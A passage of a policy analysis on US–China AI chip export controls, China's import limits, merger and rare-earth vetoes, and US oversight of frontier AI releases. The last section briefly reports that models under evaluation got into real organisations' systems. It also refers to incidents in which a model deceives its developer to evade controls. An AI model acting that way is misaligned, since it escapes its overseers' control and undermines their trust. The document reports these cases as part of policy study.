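Seven of these nine allocations are exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests a cap. Any cap must have applied separately to each supplier or legal entity, because ByteDance and Tencent each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and approval for another 75,000 from AMD through a subsidiary.

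Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). This overlap may not mean that the two departments disagreed, because the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr notes, and the Pentagon also takes part in licence reviews. Its recommendations on these applications would show whether it accepted the sales or objected and was overruled.

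### How many chips arrived

On 14 July Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The statement covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about that many, according to one Reuters source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Five such companies would have had about 50,000 chips in total.

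Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This was about 2 percent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, the sales would equal 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or 7 to 11 percent of what BIS had approved by May.

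Two anonymous sources also told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, because at $25,000 each the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times as much. They would also exceed the known approvals, since at least 300,000 of the 879,868 approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia. BIS may have approved more after May, or the stockpile may include chips that Nvidia has not yet recorded as sold. The estimate deserves less weight than Nvidia's accounts because its sources are anonymous.

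On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. Kress did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Three months earlier, Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China that quarter, but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of chips there. If Nvidia could not forecast its licensed sales one quarter ahead, the system scores poorly on predictability.

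### Which government restricted the sales

Chinese customs reportedly blocked the H200 at first. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models, according to The Information, as cited by Reuters. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By August China was issuing import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

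| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS to approve, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD |
| BIS approved | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD |
| Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Nvidia sold under licence, late July to late October | Perhaps 60,000 to 96,000, at assumed prices |
| Buyers reportedly received by early November | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |

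The rows don't cover quite the same chips or dates, but they suggest that China's limit was the binding one. By the summer of 2026 Washington had approved far more chips than Beijing would admit, so a somewhat lower American limit would have changed little. In CoCom the strictest member's veto made most of the others redundant, and for chips that BIS had already licensed, the strictest reviewer was the buyer's own government.

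The two governments also disagreed about where the chips could be used. The United States reportedly required buyers to use them in China, while Chinese officials told companies to use them abroad. James reports that most of each company's US-approved quota, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Hong Kong might satisfy both governments because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to power the chips that must stay there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Each government's veto seemed to leave room for large sales, but together they left almost no usable location for the chips.

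Nvidia's halt also restricted sales. Harvey Jones, who chairs Nvidia's board, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It is unclear from this remark whether Nvidia stopped because of Beijing's import limits, political pressure in Washington or something else.

### Whether Washington can rely on Beijing's veto

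An American official who wanted fewer H200s in China might be content with this outcome. Beijing's refusals cost the United States nothing to enforce, and the wish behind them, to depend less on American technology, is unlikely to disappear in a year. The refusals also lend some support to the American case for exporting the chips, because Beijing may share one of its assumptions, that imports would weaken China's own chip industry.

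But Beijing does not decide which shipments to allow based on the danger they pose to the United States. The Information reported that Beijing would allow H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running finished models. Training worries Washington most, because US controls aim to keep China from developing the most advanced models.

Suppose Washington licenses 50,000 chips for training and 50,000 for inference, and Beijing, to use invented rates, admits 20 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. Only 11,000 chips arrive, 10,000 of them for training. Beijing's review has cut the total by 89 percent but raised the share for training, the more worrying use, from 50 to 91 percent. In the earlier examples, each reviewer was more likely to stop a dangerous transfer than a harmless one, but here Beijing is more likely to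 block chips for the less worrying use.

Beijing's restriction is also likely to loosen when it matters most to Washington, because China has the strongest reason to admit the H200 when its own processors fall short. According to the Reuters report on the stockpile, Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities.

Washington could not easily replace Beijing's veto at short notice. If 600,000 licensed chips really are in Hong Kong, they have already passed the American review and could enter mainland China within weeks of a policy change in Beijing. BIS could revoke licences only for chips that had not yet left. If the US instead capped licences at the number of chips it was willing to see in China, that limit would hold whatever Beijing decided. The existing approvals make sense as a security limit only if Washington would accept all 879,868 chips arriving in China.

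A count of H200s also leaves out substitutes. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price exceeded $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter. Nobody has said how many of the cards will go into AI data centres or how well they could replace H200s, but the order suggests that the H200 shortage shifted at least some demand to these cards.

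### Renting and the AI Diffusion Rule

Renting chips avoids Chinese customs because the chips stay abroad and the customer connects over the internet. Before November 2026, BIS also had less to review when chips were rented. A data centre in a third country might have needed a licence to obtain its chips, but it could then take on Chinese customers without a new shipment.

BIS had tried to cover third countries with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide under a system of country tiers, with the lightest treatment for close allies. It also created controls on the weights of certain AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the later rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licensing requirement would have made it harder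 to build capacity abroad for Chinese customers, but it would also have burdened many buyers with no connection to China.

Industry and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The protesters had no formal veto, and BIS did not need approval from Congress or a court. BIS took four months to abandon the rule and another 18 months to replace it.

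During those 18 months, BIS neither enforced nor formally repealed the rule. Parts of it repeated or strengthened earlier BIS guidance, and according to Morrison Foerster it was unclear whether those parts still applied. A data-centre operator could not tell from the regulations which of them BIS meant to apply. The uncertainty may have deterred cautious companies from taking Chinese customers and left the business to less cautious ones. If so, it restricted chip rental regardless of how dangerous each rental was.

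The November 2026 rule includes assertions about the legal status of older data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". An operator that treated the non-enforcement announcement as permission may therefore face a dispute over contracts it signed before the rule existed.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Whether it applies depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, as well as where the data centre is. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening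 an office in Singapore.

Computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The threshold equals about 758 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

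The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance reportedly received through direct sales are 13 times the threshold. The 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Tencent would be 99 times the threshold if they were all H200s. Both routes now require a licence at these volumes, but the US government treated them differently within one year. It was willing to let a company own tens of thousands of chips in China, where American inspectors have little access, while requiring a licence to use 800 in a data centre that an ally might be able to inspect.

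The rule counts the capacity of "linked data centers" together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting capacity across buildings. Linked data centers are facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. Operators must decide whether their network meets that description, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to press BIS on how the aggregation works.

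The licence requirement still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre buys 2,000 H200s for local banks and later rents half of them to a Chinese developer, the new use exceeds the threshold, and the operator needs a licence even though the original export was lawful. The same applies to a company that now holds the chips but had no part in the first sale.

BIS added a second control, based on location. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying customers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, subject to reporting. A chip export to a Malaysian hospital group therefore needs a licence, while one to a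 qualifying American cloud company in the same city does not. But the rule on data-centre use still applies if the American company rents enough capacity to a Chinese customer.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A review may take longer than that, since more than half the exporters in the CSIS survey reported that their reviews took over 180 days on average.

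The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights. It keeps one licence exception for chip manufacturing, and US controls still apply worldwide to foreign chips made with American technology. It should cause fewer false refusals in most countries than the tiered system it replaces, because it concentrates on Chinese customers and five locations. But it depends heavily on what suppliers know about who owns their customers. Exporters and data centres must check this, and a company that fails to recognise a customer's Chinese parent may never send BIS an application. Toshiba's machines escaped CoCom's review in a similar way.

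### Writing a rule outside BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is an unusual announcement. It describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. BIS issued the rule under its own authority and will have to apply it.

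BIS gave no reason for the arrangement. It had reportedly left several drafted rules unpublished for months in 2025, so the White House may have decided that waiting for BIS would take too long. BIS may also have used the wording to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted. On either reading, BIS could delay a rule only for as long as the President's staff tolerated the delay, and it could not veto a rule against orders from above.

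BIS also skipped the usual public comment stage by issuing the 132-page text as an interim final rule, which took effect before anyone could comment. It cited the Export Control Reform Act as authority for skipping prior notice. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already binds them. Skipping prior notice made the update faster and gave Chinese customers less time to sign contracts before the rule applied. It also gave data-centre operators no formal chance to point out problems with the threshold or the 90-day period beforehand.

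The Treasury and the National Security Council bypassed BIS and got the rule written quickly, but only BIS can issue licences under it. BIS therefore has a new stream of applications to decide, and if it lacks the staff, it will be slow to administer the rule.

The episode also shows a limit of the rule. Because there were so few rule vetoes, the administration could close a gap in the controls once it decided to, but a later White House could reopen it just as quickly.

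### Chips that avoid review

Some chips reach China without the required licence, usually through intermediaries or companies in third countries. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had travelled by indirect routes in 2026, but they gave no number. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia's licence applications included requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". That is the committee's description of the companies, and being named in an application is not evidence that a company diverted chips.

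The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China covers an earlier year, 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of chips smuggled that year at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because researchers have to rely on press reports, court cases and sellers' claims.

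Even the middle of that range would exceed the licensed H200 deliveries that Reuters could identify by November 2026, though the two figures cover different years and mixes of chips. If diversion is anywhere near that large, the reviewers' accuracy on the applications they see is a poor guide to the total, as the earlier arithmetic on unreviewed routes showed. At the bottom of the range, licensing decisions and rental would matter much more. The uncertainty about diversion is therefore large enough to change which repair deserves priority.

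By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under US export controls, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These high prices suggest that buyers cannot get all the chips they want and that the restrictions as a whole are having some effect. High prices also make smuggling more profitable.

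The rise in price does not show which government caused the shortage. In October 2025, when the United States still barred the H200 entirely, a server cost a third of its later price. The price rose even as the United States loosened its policy. Growing demand for AI probably explains some of the increase, and China's import limits may explain some of the rest.

### Why the gap between models is a poor test

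Chip controls act directly only on computing power, but a model's quality also depends on training methods and data. The gap between the best Chinese and American models, which people often use to judge the controls, is therefore an imperfect measure of whether they work.

Suppose a model's quality depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that methods everywhere become four times as efficient each year. A Chinese developer with a quarter of an American rival's computing power and equally efficient methods would match the rival's current model in one year, without any more computing power. If its methods were already twice as efficient as the rival's, it would need only one more doubling, which would take six months, even though the controls restricted just as much computing power.

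A six-month gap could arise if controls removed three-quarters of a Chinese developer's computing power. It could also arise without effective controls, if the developer had as many chips as its rival but used methods half as efficient. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how much computing power each developer used, including from rented and diverted chips.

Timing is another difficulty, because a change in the gap soon after a change in the rules may reflect decisions made long before. H200s that arrived in August 2026 can't have helped train a model that a Chinese company finished training in June, and companies can keep training models for years on chips they bought before a control took effect.

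A country short of chips might use most of them to train a single leading model and have too few left to serve many users or run many AI agents at once. Its best model would then look close to the best American models even though export controls had sharply reduced how much AI the country could use. Beijing wants to save H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese processors, which would tend to produce this pattern.

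Chip deliveries and rented capacity are closer to what the controls are meant to change. Congress's release gives the number of licensed chips, and Nvidia's accounts give the value of its own sales. If BIS required data centres to report the computing power they rent to Chinese companies, including amounts below the threshold, it could check whether a fall in direct sales led to a rise in rentals.

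## Deals and supplies stopped by one government

China blocked H200 sales that Washington had already approved. It has had a similar power over semiconductor mergers since 2008, when its Anti-Monopoly Law took effect. Large chip companies usually need clearance for a merger in every major market where they sell, wherever their headquarters are, so one missing clearance can stop the deal.

### Mergers that ran out of time

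In October 2016 Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars. It later raised its offer to about $44 billion. Eight of the nine jurisdictions whose approval it needed, including the United States and the European Union, cleared the deal. China had still not decided when the companies' deadline passed on 25 July 2018. About two-thirds of Qualcomm's revenue came from China, so it could hardly go ahead without China's permission. Qualcomm gave up and paid NXP a $2 billion fee.

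China never formally refused the deal. Its regulator said afterwards that Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not settled its concerns about competition, and the government denied any link to the trade war that had begun that month. But after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in December, the White House said Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies proposed it again, which Qualcomm declined to do. The chip market had changed little in four months, so the offer suggests that trade relations played at least some part.

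In February 2022, Intel agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker, for $5.4 billion. It abandoned the deal 18 months later and paid Tower $353 million. Intel blamed missing regulatory approvals but did not say which countries had or had not approved the deal. Press reports said the missing approval was China's, and China gave no public reason.

Merger contracts have deadlines, so a regulator can block a merger by waiting until the deadline passes, without issuing a refusal that it would have to justify.

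Some delayed deals are eventually approved. Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in January 2024 to buy the simulation company Ansys for $35 billion. By the end of May 2025, the European Union, Britain and the United States had cleared the deal with conditions. That week, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, and China cleared the merger on 14 July. One of China's conditions was that the merged company honour its existing contracts with Chinese customers.

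The regulator may have needed the time, but the order of events suggests a trade. Synopsys waited as long as Intel had, so the length of a review does not reliably predict its outcome.

### Nexperia and the missing car parts

Before Qualcomm's bid failed, NXP had sold the business that made its simplest products, such as diodes and transistors. That business became Nexperia, a Dutch company that now belongs to the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe and sends them to China for cutting and packaging. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

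Wingtech had been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. This gave him the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. Karremans cited serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that Europe would lose its technology and production.

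Nexperia's European executives also went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In early October the court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an independent custodian. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court records showed that US officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the coming rule.

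China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished parts. Later that month, with the ban still in place, Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan, saying that the plant's managers had not kept to agreed payment terms.

As with gallium, the price of Nexperia's parts did not indicate how much damage losing them would do. The parts often cost a few cents each, but carmakers test each component before using it in a design, so changing supplier can take months. Honda, which was not involved in the dispute over Nexperia, stopped production at a Mexican plant in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the loss at about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) of operating profit.

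The governments backed down fairly quickly. China announced exemptions for some exports on 1 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But he could not lift the court's measures, and the head office did not resume wafer deliveries. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into the company and left the court's measures in place.

The split between the two halves of Nexperia has since widened. The Chinese operation's top executive says it went from losing its wafers to mass production on 12-inch wafers in under 11 months (Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state newspaper China Daily). Nexperia's head office is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a rival supply chain (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply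 chain*). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for enforcing the Dutch measures (Zhang (2026), *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*).

In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, another state newspaper. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia plan to ask investors about buying a stake. More than a year after both governments relaxed their vetoes, the dispute over who controls the company was still unresolved.

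### The US rule on subsidiaries

The rule that reached Nexperia closed a gap in the Entity List, which had covered a named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm abroad and buy through it until BIS found and listed that firm too. BIS explains in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that it therefore extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

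Shares held by different listed companies are added together, so a firm is covered if one owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. An exporter that can't work out who owns its customer has to resolve the question, find a licence exception or apply for a licence, so the default is no sale when ownership is uncertain.

A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury adds companies to the list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list. Under the new rule, doing so would also keep the company's subsidiaries under restriction unless the committee agreed to an exception.

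When BIS suspended the rule for a year, it estimated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications, about 0.8 percent of the number it processed in 2025. The estimate leaves out sales that exporters would have dropped without applying, so a count of applications can badly understate a rule's effects.

### China's rare-earth licences

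Rare earths are metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, while China and the United States were raising tariffs on each other, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

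On 9 October, ten days after the US subsidiaries rule took effect, China announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over some goods made entirely outside China. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that a foreign-made item on China's list would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. A listed magnet part worth $1,000 would need a licence if it contained $1 of those rare earths. The usual US threshold for American content in foreign goods is 25 percent, although it is lower for some destinations and zero for some technology.

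China also adopted its own version of the American ownership test. In principle, it would refuse exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists, and to subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by those companies, according to a translated notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM 2025). It would review applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that the ministry said it was acting because foreign buyers had passed Chinese rare earths on for military use. BIS also gives stopping resale as the reason for many of its own controls.

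A source cited in the newsletter Geopolitechs said ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. Under the new controls, an advanced lithography machine could have needed Dutch and American permission to leave Europe and Chinese permission for some of its parts.

### Two suspensions and their extension

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend the newest measures.

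| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | China | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September | United States | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries |
| 30 September | Netherlands | Takes power over Nexperia's decisions |
| 4 October | China | Bars exports by Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 9 October | China | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods |
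| 7 November | China | Suspends the 9 October controls for a year |
| 10 November | United States | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year |
| 9 November 2026 | China and United States | Extend both suspensions to 10 January 2027 |

The US Treasury Secretary announced the American suspension in a television interview. The news did not come from BIS, which had issued the rule (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). BIS then suspended the rule without considering the public comments it had invited. BIS had no veto over this 2025 decision, which was made above it, and the same was true of the data-centre rule a year later.

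China's suspension did not affect the April licences, which were still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China had promised general licences, which should spare approved exporters from applying for every shipment, but in November 2026 rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels, according to a Reuters analysis on AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, and has extended that suspension to 27 January 2027 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*, 2026).

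If nobody acts before a suspension ends, the restrictions come back. BIS wrote this into its 2025 rule, which would have restored the controls on 10 November 2026. Each government must therefore keep renewing its suspension, and each new deadline gives the other government something to bargain with. The latest extension lasts only 62 days, so a manufacturer choosing a magnet supplier for next year's cars can't tell which rules will apply.

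### Bargaining counter or deterrent

A government can trade away a licensing rule meant to stop dangerous transfers. BIS had said that national security required the subsidiaries rule, or a stricter one, because listed companies were evading the old one. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule because the United States accepted the risk of evasion in return for rare earths, although companies could evade the old rule as easily as before. For at least 14 months, a listed company has again been able to buy through a separate subsidiary unless some other control applies.

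A government also gains leverage by granting licences slowly. A former Chinese foreign ministry official told Reuters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise "all at once". By this logic, a dispute about soybeans or chips may delay a harmless magnet order, and the applicant can infer little from the order's chance of approval about how dangerous officials think it is.

A more favourable reading is that each government found out in October 2025 how much the other could hurt it, and both stepped back within weeks. They have since renewed the truce, set up a Board of Trade and agreed to improve communication about AI risks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the extension agreed in September 2026 would provide a stable setting for talks (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension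 creates space to advance talks*, 2026). The United States would probably have kept the subsidiaries rule without the rare-earth threat, and that rule and the tariffs gave China more reason to suspend its October controls.

A simple model shows when such a truce can last. Suppose each government gains g in every round from its own restriction and loses l from the other's, where l is larger than g. If both suspend, each gets zero. A government that breaks the truce gains g before the other reacts, and then gets g − l in every later round. Let d, a number below 1, be how much a government cares about each round compared with the one before. Breaking the truce does not pay if

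g + (g − l)d/(1 − d) ≤ 0, which simplifies to d ≥ g/l.

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, the truce holds if d is at least 0.4, so even fairly impatient governments would keep it. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of gain to loss matters. If each side finds other suppliers and the loss falls to 2.5, d must be at least 0.8. If the loss falls to 2, no truce can hold in this model.

Using a veto encourages those it cuts off to find other suppliers. Nexperia's Chinese operation replaced its European wafers within a year, so cutting them off again would now do much less damage. A country that stockpiles rare earths or opens its own refineries weakens China's threat to cut off supplies in the same way. This makes the country safer, but it also gives it less reason to keep a truce.

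The record supports the deterrence argument only partly, at best. China had already shown in the spring of 2025 what its rare-earth licences could do, and the United States still issued the subsidiaries rule. The American rule on renting chips took effect in November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but it had extended its own suspension ten days earlier. The truce seems to have kept particular measures on hold without preventing new ones elsewhere.

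The model also includes only the two governments. Honda's lost production counts toward l only to the extent that Washington or Beijing cares about it, and the Netherlands was not represented in Busan, although one of the disputes was over a Dutch company. Two governments can find a confrontation tolerable while companies in other countries bear much of the loss.

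## Overlapping rules for AI models

Chips and rare earths cross borders as physical goods, so a government can block individual shipments. An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. If a developer publishes the file, anyone can copy it, and no later order can recall the copies. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can switch the model off the day it is ordered to.

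Some of the findings on chips also apply to AI models. Releasing a downloadable model is one decision that covers every user, so a wrong approval can do more harm than wrongly approving one chip shipment. This strengthens the case for several reviewers in series. The case is weaker for a hosted model, because reviewers can still block it after release. Unreviewed routes matter at least as much as they do for chips, since an American review would not cover the widely used Chinese open-weight models.

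Models can also do damage before release, which a veto over release comes too late to prevent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models under evaluation got into real organisations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Who can stop an American release

In early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Three states have laws on the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework the developer published, but the state doesn't approve the framework or the model. A developer can therefore release a model without first getting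 approval from California or a court. A court could order the developer to withdraw the model, but only after someone sued and persuaded a judge.

Federal review of frontier models, the most capable ones, is voluntary. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit these models for a 30-day review, according to two members of Congress in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the big companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. Small developers that haven't seen the criteria can't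 predict the result of a review.

The review may still work as a veto in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company could legally ignore the reviewers, but it might not want to antagonise the White House.

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) also signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work and no stated power to stop a release. Each company hires its own auditors, much as NASA's space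 flight programme funded the agency's reliability office. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

### OpenAI's reviews of its own models

That leaves the developer with the clearest power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisory group has no veto, but the board committee can halt releases. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

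Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before a final review. The two formal requests are some evidence that the committee uses its power, but they don't show how many models it should have stopped and didn't.

Reviews that rely on the same tests can all miss the same problem. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that its existing tests had missed. An advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee that read the same test results would have missed these failures too. Adding a fourth reader would not have helped, though a different test might have. OpenAI caught the failures by observing limited internal use of the model. It then paused access, which it could do because the weights had not left its servers, and used what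 it had learned to build new tests.

### Attempts to override state laws

Any state can adopt a new requirement without the others, and a company that sells nationwide has to meet them all. Companies therefore have a reason to want pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If that federal law were weak, only Congress could strengthen it.

In 2025 senators tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They tied it to broadband money to get around limits on what a budget bill may contain, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

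The next attempt at pre-emption included federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the pre-emption made it harmful on balance.

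The federal draft defined a critical safety incident differently from the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition was broader in that it did not require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. Developers would have had to check each incident against both definitions unless the federal law pre-empted the state laws, in which case they might have stopped reporting deceptive models.

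In July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The sponsors had turned a draft into a bill in seven weeks, but progress then slowed. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House leaders decide which bills get a vote, so they can hold up a bill without publicly opposing it.

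Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

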